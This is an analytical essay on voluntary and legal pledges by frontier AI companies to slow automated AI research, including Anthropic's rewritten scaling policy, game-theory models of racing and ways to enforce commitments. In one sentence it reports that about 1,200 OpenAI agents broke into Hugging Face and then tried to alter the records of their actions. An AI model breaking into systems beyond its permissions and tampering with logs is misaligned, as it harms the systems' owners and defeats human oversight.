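When employees of the leading AI companies published their letter in July 2026, critics accused them of seeking rules to protect their employers, signaling virtue, being naive about China, and asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The last two complaints don't fit together well, since someone who wants the labs to stop can't be very worried about losing to China. Some opponents object to slowing AI at all. Others would accept a slowdown but object to promising it or writing it into law, and a better pledge might win them over.

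### Rules that only large companies can afford

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies get rules that suit them. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. In a hypothetical case where compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $50 million would spend 40%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) made a similar point in July, saying that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts they would need.

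But Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a business that adapts a small model for its own use would be exempt. Sacks's charge is stronger if the law defines "frontier" badly. In October he criticized an earlier bill, drafted by Anthropic, that treated any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

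He has a point, because a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $50 million today would cost about $1.6 million in ten years. Lawmakers could raise the threshold over time or add a financial test, like the one in Anthropic's June proposal. But exempting small companies has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and modify.

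The waiting period would be a poor way to keep out competitors. It binds only a company that has just trained a frontier model, while companies further behind can carry on and narrow the gap. Amodei claimed in August that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026), and the waiting period fits that description. Compulsory audits fit it less well, because a startup that reached the frontier would have to pay for them before it had the leaders' revenue.

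In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down by themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to suspending competition law "so you can form a cartel", and to an approval process that would replace product liability. These are objections to the legal backing that a reciprocal pledge needs, so they don't apply to a unilateral pledge. He probably doesn't think a slowdown is necessary either, since he told CBS News that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

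Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. Europe is also relying on liability. From December 9, 2026, its strict liability rules for products will cover standalone software, so an injured person won't have to prove the maker was careless. This should make companies more careful about ordinary defects, but it does much less to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

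### Evidence about Anthropic's motives

The most awkward evidence for Anthropic is the October bill, which it had circulated to lawmakers and Politico published. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes its main provisions:

- Outside evaluators would assess the companies, but they could certify themselves.
- To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.
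- The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. The bill did not tell it to consider the harm from *not* blocking the model.
- State laws on frontier AI would no longer apply.

Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests won out over its concern for safety. But the bill doesn't fit Sacks's charge very well, because a company that wanted to keep startups out would favor strict, expensive licensing, while self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill looks more like an attempt to replace stronger state rules with weak federal ones. Hashim sees it as an attempt at self-protection by a company the executive branch had already targeted.

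Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He also promised to revise its language on state laws. Amodei's November outline is considerably tougher than the draft. It would let the government block models and leave states free to go further in most areas. The criticism may have caused the change, or Anthropic may have been planning it anyway.

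Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcement. Investors may have expected the rules to protect the company, but the shares had dipped below their initial price the week before and might have been recovering anyway. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. That would count against a selfish motive, though it is his own account.

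Even good evidence of a company's motive for proposing the plan couldn't show whether the plan is good, because a company can profit from a rule that also makes everybody safer, and can sincerely propose a bad one.

### Companies that write their own rules

Karpf, who doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. Even leaders who mean well can revise a proposal whenever it gets in the way of commercial goals. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause gives this argument some support.

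Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. The evaluators' pay is also a problem. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn that much from funders heavily invested in Anthropic aren't very independent, and those who earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside its staff will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its accountants at Arthur Andersen.

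Karpf and Sacks both distrust Anthropic's plan, but Sacks wants less regulation and Karpf wants more. Karpf would like the Federal Trade Commission to enforce existing rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. Karpf's objections therefore don't apply to a slowdown, even one promised in advance, if the government sets and enforces the terms. Amodei's November outline partly addresses this concern, since it would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Congress would still have to decide who chooses and pays the evaluators. It could, for instance, charge the companies a fee and have a public agency hire them.

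### Research that AI can't speed up

Other opponents doubt that automated research would lead to runaway progress. An AI system may write code in seconds, but experiments still take time to run, and a company has a limited number of chips to run them on. If these opponents are right, a trigger based on how much of the research AI does could take effect even when there is no danger of runaway progress.

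Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how this could happen. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of research time that AI can speed up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
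| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

If half of research time goes to work that AI can't speed up, research will never go more than twice as fast, however good the AI becomes. The doubling METR reported at Anthropic in October therefore doesn't refute the argument that such work limits acceleration. It is evidence against predictions of no acceleration, but progress could double once and then level off. A second doubling would be much harder to reconcile with the argument.

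The formula assumes that the slow parts stay slow, but researchers have a strong incentive to work around them, and Chan and colleagues discuss several ways they might. A company can keep improving a model it has already trained instead of waiting three months for a new training run. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, but models can learn from their own attempts at problems when a computer can check the answers. This works well in mathematics and coding, and probably in much of AI research, but less well in biology, where feedback often comes from slow, expensive laboratory work.

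It is less clear how far researchers can get around a shortage of chips. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. Tasks that AI can't do could also slow progress, but Chan and colleagues cite a model in which progress still explodes if software and hardware research are both automated fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

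The paper concludes that AI could overcome these obstacles, but it calls the evidence mixed. Its authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. People at these companies have seen more of the relevant data than anyone else, but they may be inclined to believe in what they are building. Independent measurements don't settle the question either, since Epoch AI had seen no speed-up by August and METR's later finding concerns only one company.

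If the bottleneck argument is right, it removes the main reason for slowing down, but not every reason. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and then tried to tamper with the records of what they had done did so without an intelligence explosion. And if progress leveled off at five times its old pace, society would still have to deal with five years' worth of new abilities every year.

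The argument is also a good reason to tie the trigger to the rate of progress instead of to how much of the research AI does. Even then, the pledge could take effect just before progress leveled off. Anthropic tries to exclude this case by requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, but its threshold then depends on a forecast.

### Lost ground and delayed benefits

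Amodei wants to slow AI down but thinks a pause would go too far. In his September essay, he argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If careful American companies paused, developers in China or less careful ones in the US would keep going and might end up ahead with worse safeguards.

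This objection applies to any slowdown, pledged or not. It is strongest against a long slowdown by one company or country. A country that slows down for less time than its lead stays ahead, so the objection is weaker against a short delay and much weaker against a joint one.

Lifland has the best reply. He agrees that the American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks safety requires. But he sees this as a reason to negotiate, because even winning the race would not give the United States enough time. He would pause first and resume only if talks fail, which would risk part of that lead for a chance at a deal.

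The Institute for Progress would instead lengthen America's lead, to give American companies more time to manage the risks. It recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures to stop foreign rivals from copying the abilities of American models. One reader objected that extending the lead would presumably mean more work on capabilities, which the institute wants to pace. Most of these measures would hold China back without speeding up American research. But the institute also wants more electricity and data centers at home, which could both lengthen the lead and speed up that research.

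The institute's proposal to move resources from research to spreading existing AI would save many of the benefits, but it wouldn't help a patient who needs a drug that only a much better model could discover.

### The vagueness of "pacing"

These costs are hard to weigh without knowing what a slowdown would involve, as Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress argue in an essay on the economics blogger Noah Smith's site. They say the employees' letter implies three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that building the option to "pace" it is a good response.

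They think the first claim has reasonable support. The length of the engineering tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. But full automation may be further away than the companies think. In a simple forecast, METR predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, whereas leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that full automation could come by 2028.

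Fist and Khan find the risks plausible but hard to evaluate. One is that a company could gain too much power by using its best models privately. Companies already seem to use models privately for weeks or months before releasing them, and the gap between private and public AI would widen if progress sped up.

This risk shows why the vagueness of "pacing" matters, since the term covers rules that can have opposite effects. A rule that delayed a model's release but not its use inside the company would widen the gap. Amodei's waiting period, which restricts a new model's use in research but not its sale, would tend to narrow it. Someone could sensibly support one rule and oppose the other.

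Fist and Khan therefore conclude that the third claim depends on implementation. They ask which research activities a rule would cover, where the freed resources should go, and how long policymakers have to decide. They object to promising something undefined, but they don't oppose slowing down, and they favor defining thresholds in advance.

Anthropic had not answered such questions by October. Mowshowitz quotes Cimino as saying that the draft bill left out Amodei's ideas on pacing partly because they were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is specific enough for forecasters to estimate its effects. His other proposal, to block models above certain levels of ability until safety catches up, is much harder to assess because it could stop nearly every new frontier model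 or none, depending on the levels Congress chose.

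## Whether an early promise survives later competition

If a company makes its pledge to slow down years before the trigger is met, it gives up almost nothing at the time, because the slowdown is distant and may never be needed. The pledge immediately helps the company hire people who worry about AI, earns it goodwill from lawmakers and gives it an answer to critics. By the time the trigger is met, the company has already had most of those benefits but still has to slow down. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that looked best beforehand is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

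The cost of keeping a promise to pause can also grow enormously after it is made. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it first pledged to pause in September 2023. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that three years later the company's revenue in a single quarter was $16.8 billion, about four times that earlier value.

### A game between two companies

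Suppose two companies reach the trigger at the same time, and each must either slow down or race. These payoffs are invented, and the first number in each pair is our company's.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Our company slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Our company races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Our company gets 1 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to slow down doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

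A penalty for breach does help. If a company loses more than 1 by breaking its pledge, it no longer gains by racing in either column. If outsiders detect a breach only with probability *q*, a penalty of *P* lowers the company's payoff by *qP* on average, so *P* must exceed 1/*q*. The penalty must therefore exceed 2 if half of all breaches are detected, and if only one in five is detected it must exceed 5, which is more than the company could get by winning the race outright.

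The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only one of them has pledged, it keeps its promise and gets 0 while its rival gets 4. People who would slow down only if their rivals are bound too fear this outcome.

The classic work on commitment is Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling imagines a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but expects him to go to the police. The victim's promise of silence is worthless, since he will have no reason to keep it once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a crime of his own, so that the kidnapper could expose him in return. Schelling also points out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend them money or sign a contract with them. In both cases, one party makes its promise believable by giving the other the power to hurt it.

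Companies that will deal with each other again can use a milder penalty by refusing to cooperate in the future. Suppose they play the same game repeatedly, and neither ever slows down again once one of them has raced. The company that races first gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *d*, the expected loss is 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the gain when *d* is above one third.

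Many small promises are more likely to hold than one big one, and Schelling recommended them. A company that skips one 14-day waiting period gains two weeks but risks all future cooperation. But a pledge that takes effect when AI research is fully automated has to be kept when one company may be about to win permanently, so neither company can count on another round of cooperation.

### When racing also endangers the racer

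Now suppose a company that races alone runs a serious risk of losing control of what it builds. This lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, and the other numbers stay the same. If the rival slows, our company does better to slow as well (3 instead of 2). If the rival races, it still does better to race (1 instead of 0). The right choice now depends on *p*, the probability that the rival will slow:

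- slowing pays 3*p* on average;
- racing pays 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*.

Slowing is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company needs good reason to expect the other to slow down, which inspections could provide, but the companies don't need a penalty.

Assurance gets harder with more companies. If a single company racing ahead is enough to spoil the slowdown, all the rivals have to slow. With four rivals who decide independently, each would have to be about 84% likely to slow for there to be a 50% chance that all four do (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5).

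Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The teams also feel some enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

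If everyone knows how capable everyone else is, the leader's safety level depends on its lead:

safety level = lead / *e* (up to a maximum of 1)

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the second team would not do better by cutting its own safety far enough to win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, that level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. At the greatest enmity, the leader with the same lead chooses a level of only 0.2.

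In the model, danger tends to increase as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is an argument for pledging early, before anyone knows who will be ahead. It also suggests that outside evaluators should be careful about what they reveal. Telling companies that a rival is keeping its pledge should help, but telling them exactly how far behind the rival is might do harm.

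### Which game the companies are in

Much of the disagreement about pledges is about these payoffs. People who want a joint slowdown seem to think most of the leading companies are in an assurance game, and would use a law to deal with any company that isn't. People who want to slow down immediately think the payoff for racing alone is even lower. Häggström's position is roughly that if whoever wins the race loses control of the AI, winning is no better than losing, so a company has no good reason to race even if its rivals do.

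Opponents such as Sacks would question the payoff of 3 for slowing together. If the risk is small, the companies gain from a joint slowdown mainly because their customers get less for their money, as with any cartel. On this view, the public is better off when both companies race.

People who want to set the trigger in advance could be in either game, but they need a pledge that companies will keep. An early supporter wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that very good policies of this kind might cut the risk tenfold, and was mainly worried about whether developers would adopt them and carry them out properly.

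In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma for a different reason. He says some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Such a company might prefer a race to a joint slowdown, since a slowdown would keep it behind. If so, only an outside penalty could persuade it to slow down, since it would not be moved by assurance that others would slow down too or by the prospect of future cooperation.

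The companies' incentives could also change before the trigger is met. Fully automating research would make winning more valuable and more dangerous. If the value rises faster than the danger, companies that were in an assurance game when they signed will be in a prisoner's dilemma when the pledge takes effect.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy on September 19, 2023, committing to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The promise remained in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

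From the beginning, there was an exception for competitors. Anthropic widened it in 2024, as GovAI recounts, and reversed the default in 2026:

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Effect of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic pauses | It may loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly toward catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic pauses | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones. It must then admit the danger and press the US government to act |
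| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | It must delay only if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant rival has strong safeguards |

Anthropic had loosened other parts of the policy before 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger protections, it decided that these protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. All three changes gave the company more freedom, though each had a plausible reason.

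Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic moved its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the protections it already had.

The change was especially large for automated research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, a doubling of the pace of progress. It also no longer required such a case.

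Anthropic therefore never broke the pledge by training a prohibited model, because it rewrote the policy first. Under a rule in place since 2024, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

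METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the new research threshold by July 15, less than five months after the rewrite. Under the old policy, Anthropic might soon have had to either pause or use its exception and admit publicly that its work was dangerous.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. First, it had struggled more than expected to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, partly because studies like its trial on biological risks take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Second, governments had acted slowly and become more interested in growth than in safety. Third, a single company acting alone might be unable to put some of the required safeguards in place. Anthropic cited a RAND study which found that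 security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher safeguards so weakly that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

In the policy, Anthropic also raises the familiar worry that if it paused alone, careless rivals would set the pace (the top-right corner of the game). But it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of competition it expected, before a rival had forced it to choose.

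Karnofsky led the rewrite and had argued for it for about a year. He says a large voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy, and thinks it is better to admit this early than to drop the promise at the last moment. He also argues that a rigid promise can commit a company to the wrong measures when the technology changes quickly. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial interest in the company. But he also says, against that interest, that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

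Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the exception when it had to. Karnofsky doubts that this would have alarmed anyone, since the evidence of danger would probably still have been ambiguous. Other companies might instead have learned that they could drop inconvenient promises. GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about the new policy, but came to agree that honesty was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They thought a company with an exception would be tempted to argue that it was adding little risk, even when it was adding a lot.

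### The critics who thought the pledge was binding

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", like Ulysses passing the sirens. When someone complained that the policy's first version didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that the document stated clear lines, not that the lines would never change. That is a fair reading of his words, but a reader in 2023 could easily have concluded that the lines would stay in place.

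Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, objected that people must be able to rely on a commitment when conditions are *unfavorable*. He said Anthropic and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepted part of this. He wrote that the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He agreed that the policy played some role in recruitment, but said its supporters had wanted to get such rules into law, not to prevent regulation. He also said staff had access to early discussions of something like version 3 in January 2025. If so, outsiders kept relying on the old pledge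 for about a year while insiders discussed how to replace it.

Not all the critics wanted Anthropic to keep its promise. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wanted Anthropic to stop building stronger models and campaign for a pause, but thought it would be strange to stop just because of the policy. He still wanted the company to face consequences for making a promise it would not keep.

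This fits the game, where a penalty discourages companies from breaking promises and from making ones they don't mean. Mowshowitz points out that public anger was the pledge's enforcement mechanism. Karnofsky wishes people would judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against change. That would be a good way to treat a plan, but if everyone treated pledges that way, breaking a voluntary one would no longer carry a penalty.

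Anthropic seems to have suffered little commercial harm. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its reputation probably suffered more among people who follow AI safety closely, some of whom now discount any commitment the company makes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said he could recall almost no case of an AI company keeping a promise to do something safe and expensive later.

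Mowshowitz promised in April to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. In November the company announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026) and paused general releases of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). People can reasonably disagree about whether this meets his condition. Either way, Anthropic dropped a pledge that might have required it to slow down, then slowed down when no pledge required it to, and both decisions depended on its leaders' judgment at the time.

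### Duties that depend on competitors

Anthropic's current policy requires it to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that meets the research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has "strong evidence" that *all* competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own. It must then match their level of safety, and delay until it does.

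The most likely situation falls between these two. Several companies are within a few months of each other, and at least one of them is careless or won't show what it is doing. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead, and one careless rival out of five, or missing evidence about one, is enough to cancel the other obligation. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment.

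The second rule has a further problem if every company adopts it. Each would wait for strong evidence that the others were already safe, so none would have to go first, and all of them could keep racing indefinitely without breaking their pledges.

A pledge would work better if it depended on rivals signing the same pledge rather than on their having already acted. For example, a company could promise to slow down from March 1 if four named rivals make the same promise by then. No company would have to slow down alone or be able to use the others' inaction as an excuse after signing. However, this would look even more like an agreement between competitors, so the companies would probably need protection from competition law.

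OpenAI's 2025 framework works more like Anthropic's old exception. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer produces a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more careful than the other developer. This rule could also shorten a halt at the Critical level, since the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

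OpenAI's rule is stricter than Anthropic's current one, because OpenAI keeps its duty unless it can show that a rival has behaved badly. But the test of overall risk gets easier to pass as the world gets more dangerous. Suppose a careless company has already created a 10% chance of catastrophe. Another company that adds one percentage point can call this a small increase, although it would never have accepted a 1% chance on its own. Five companies that reason this way together add about five points. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August, so this rule may change too.

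### The European Union's climate offer

Governments have made a similar promise on climate change. In 2009 the European Union adopted laws to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. Before the Copenhagen climate conference that December, it also offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

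The EU repeated the offer for years, including in the 2012 extension of the Kyoto Protocol, but it never decided that others had done enough and never adopted the 30% target for 2020.

The cost of going further fell in the meantime. In 2010 the European Commission lowered its estimate for a 20% cut from €70 billion to €48 billion a year by 2020, mainly because of the recession. It estimated that a 30% cut would cost €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the original estimate for 20%. But the condition concerned what other countries did, so the lower cost didn't trigger it. Emissions in the EU's 27 current member states were about 24% below the 1990 level in 2019 and about 31% below it in 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

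The EU kept its unconditional promise, probably because the promise was modest and had been put into binding law, with national targets and a carbon market. There is little sign that the conditional promise changed what other countries did. One reason is that it offered them very little. The extra ten percentage points came to roughly half a billion tonnes a year, or about 1% of world emissions, which was hardly enough to change energy policy in the United States or China. Nobody had defined "comparable" either, and the EU itself decided whether its condition had been met.

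A leading AI company can offer its closest rival more by slowing down, because the rival gets a valuable chance to catch up. That makes the rival more likely to accept the offer, but it also increases the temptation to exploit it by agreeing and then racing anyway.

### Raising the cost of a breach

A penalty for breaking a pledge achieves little if the company can rewrite the pledge first. California's SB 53 has this weakness because it requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with such laws, so its main policy is voluntary.

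Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring notice, say a year, before a change that weakens a pledge takes effect. A company a few months ahead of its rivals then couldn't escape its pledge by amending it when the trigger was near. A company could also adopt such a rule itself, but someone else would have to enforce it.

The size of the penalty matters too. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic's revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of its rules on general-purpose models. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, that would be about $2 billion, which is large enough for a board to take seriously.

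A company could create its own liability by depositing money that it forfeits if it breaks the pledge. If racing ahead were worth $50 billion and outsiders would detect a breach half the time, the deposit would have to exceed $100 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's account. A deposit that big would also give the company a strong reason to deny that the trigger had been met, so somebody else would have to decide whether it had.

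American consumer law offers a smaller remedy. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal data, then changed its privacy policy and rented out data it had already collected. The case is a useful precedent because the company had already rewritten its promise when the commission acted. But Gateway's customers had handed over their data under the old terms, and it would be harder to show that people who pay for a chatbot relied on a promise about how fast its maker would do research.

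Investors are more likely to push the other way. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns them AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz reads the same filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow the frontier alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Buyers of newly offered shares can sue over false statements in such a filing, so a firm pledge there would have some legal force. However, they can recover only their losses, and a breach that won the race would probably make them richer.

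Anthropic has also agreed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz. It would still have to pay during a pause, though it could use much of the computing power to serve customers. This is a commitment in Schelling's sense, but it raises the cost of keeping a pledge to slow down rather than the cost of breaking one.

Anthropic's structure could help its pledges survive competition. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the public benefit, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding, not the public, can sue over that balance. The board now only has to consult the trust about changes to a pledge, so a simple improvement would be to give the trust a veto over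 any change that weakens one. Even a veto might not stop determined founders, who can overrule the trust if employees side with them, as Mowshowitz notes.

That gives the employees some power, and they have other ways to hurt the company if it breaks its pledge. They are hard to replace, and at least 200 of them see the company's complete risk reports, so they may know that a trigger has been met before any outsider does. When one Anthropic researcher quit publicly and warned that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", the news spread far beyond the industry, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. A few hundred researchers who had promised in advance to stop work if their company broke its pledge would be a much greater threat. But many employees own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. A walkout also hurts a company less as AI takes over more of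 the research, so the staff would have the least power just when a pledge about automated research took effect.

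## Whether research automation can be measured well enough to act as a trigger

A company that intends to keep its pledge still has to know when the trigger has been met. Current measures can show that AI research has sped up a lot, but they can't reliably tell a 1.5-fold speed-up from a twofold one, and they are worse at showing how much of it is due to AI. They also depend on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, published by Georgetown University's CSET in January 2026, said the evidence came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases". A pledge makes measurement harder still, because it gives the company a reason to keep its measurements below the trigger.

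### Tests of research tasks

The simplest approach is to give models research tasks and see which they can do. METR times people on a large set of tasks and uses those times to work out the length of task a model can usually complete. That length has lately doubled about every four months, down from every seven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Such tests soon become too easy. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because METR had too few longer tasks. It added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities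 are improving rapidly* that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

The new tasks showed a weakness that the old ones had missed. METR asked models to design tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers need this kind of judgment to choose what to work on, and a computer can't check it automatically. Models' judgment seems to be improving, though. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

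Test scores can overstate how useful a model is. In one popular coding test, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated checks. Scores also depend on the tools, time and computing power testers give the model. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could use a basic setup, a short time limit or an early version of the model. To prevent this, a pledge could require tests with the best setup the company's own researchers use, and let an outsider choose some of the tasks.

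### Staff surveys and experiments

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent said Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output. Five months later the company still did not believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both could be right, since progress doesn't increase in proportion to output.

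But people are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did a randomly chosen set of their tasks with AI and the rest without it. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

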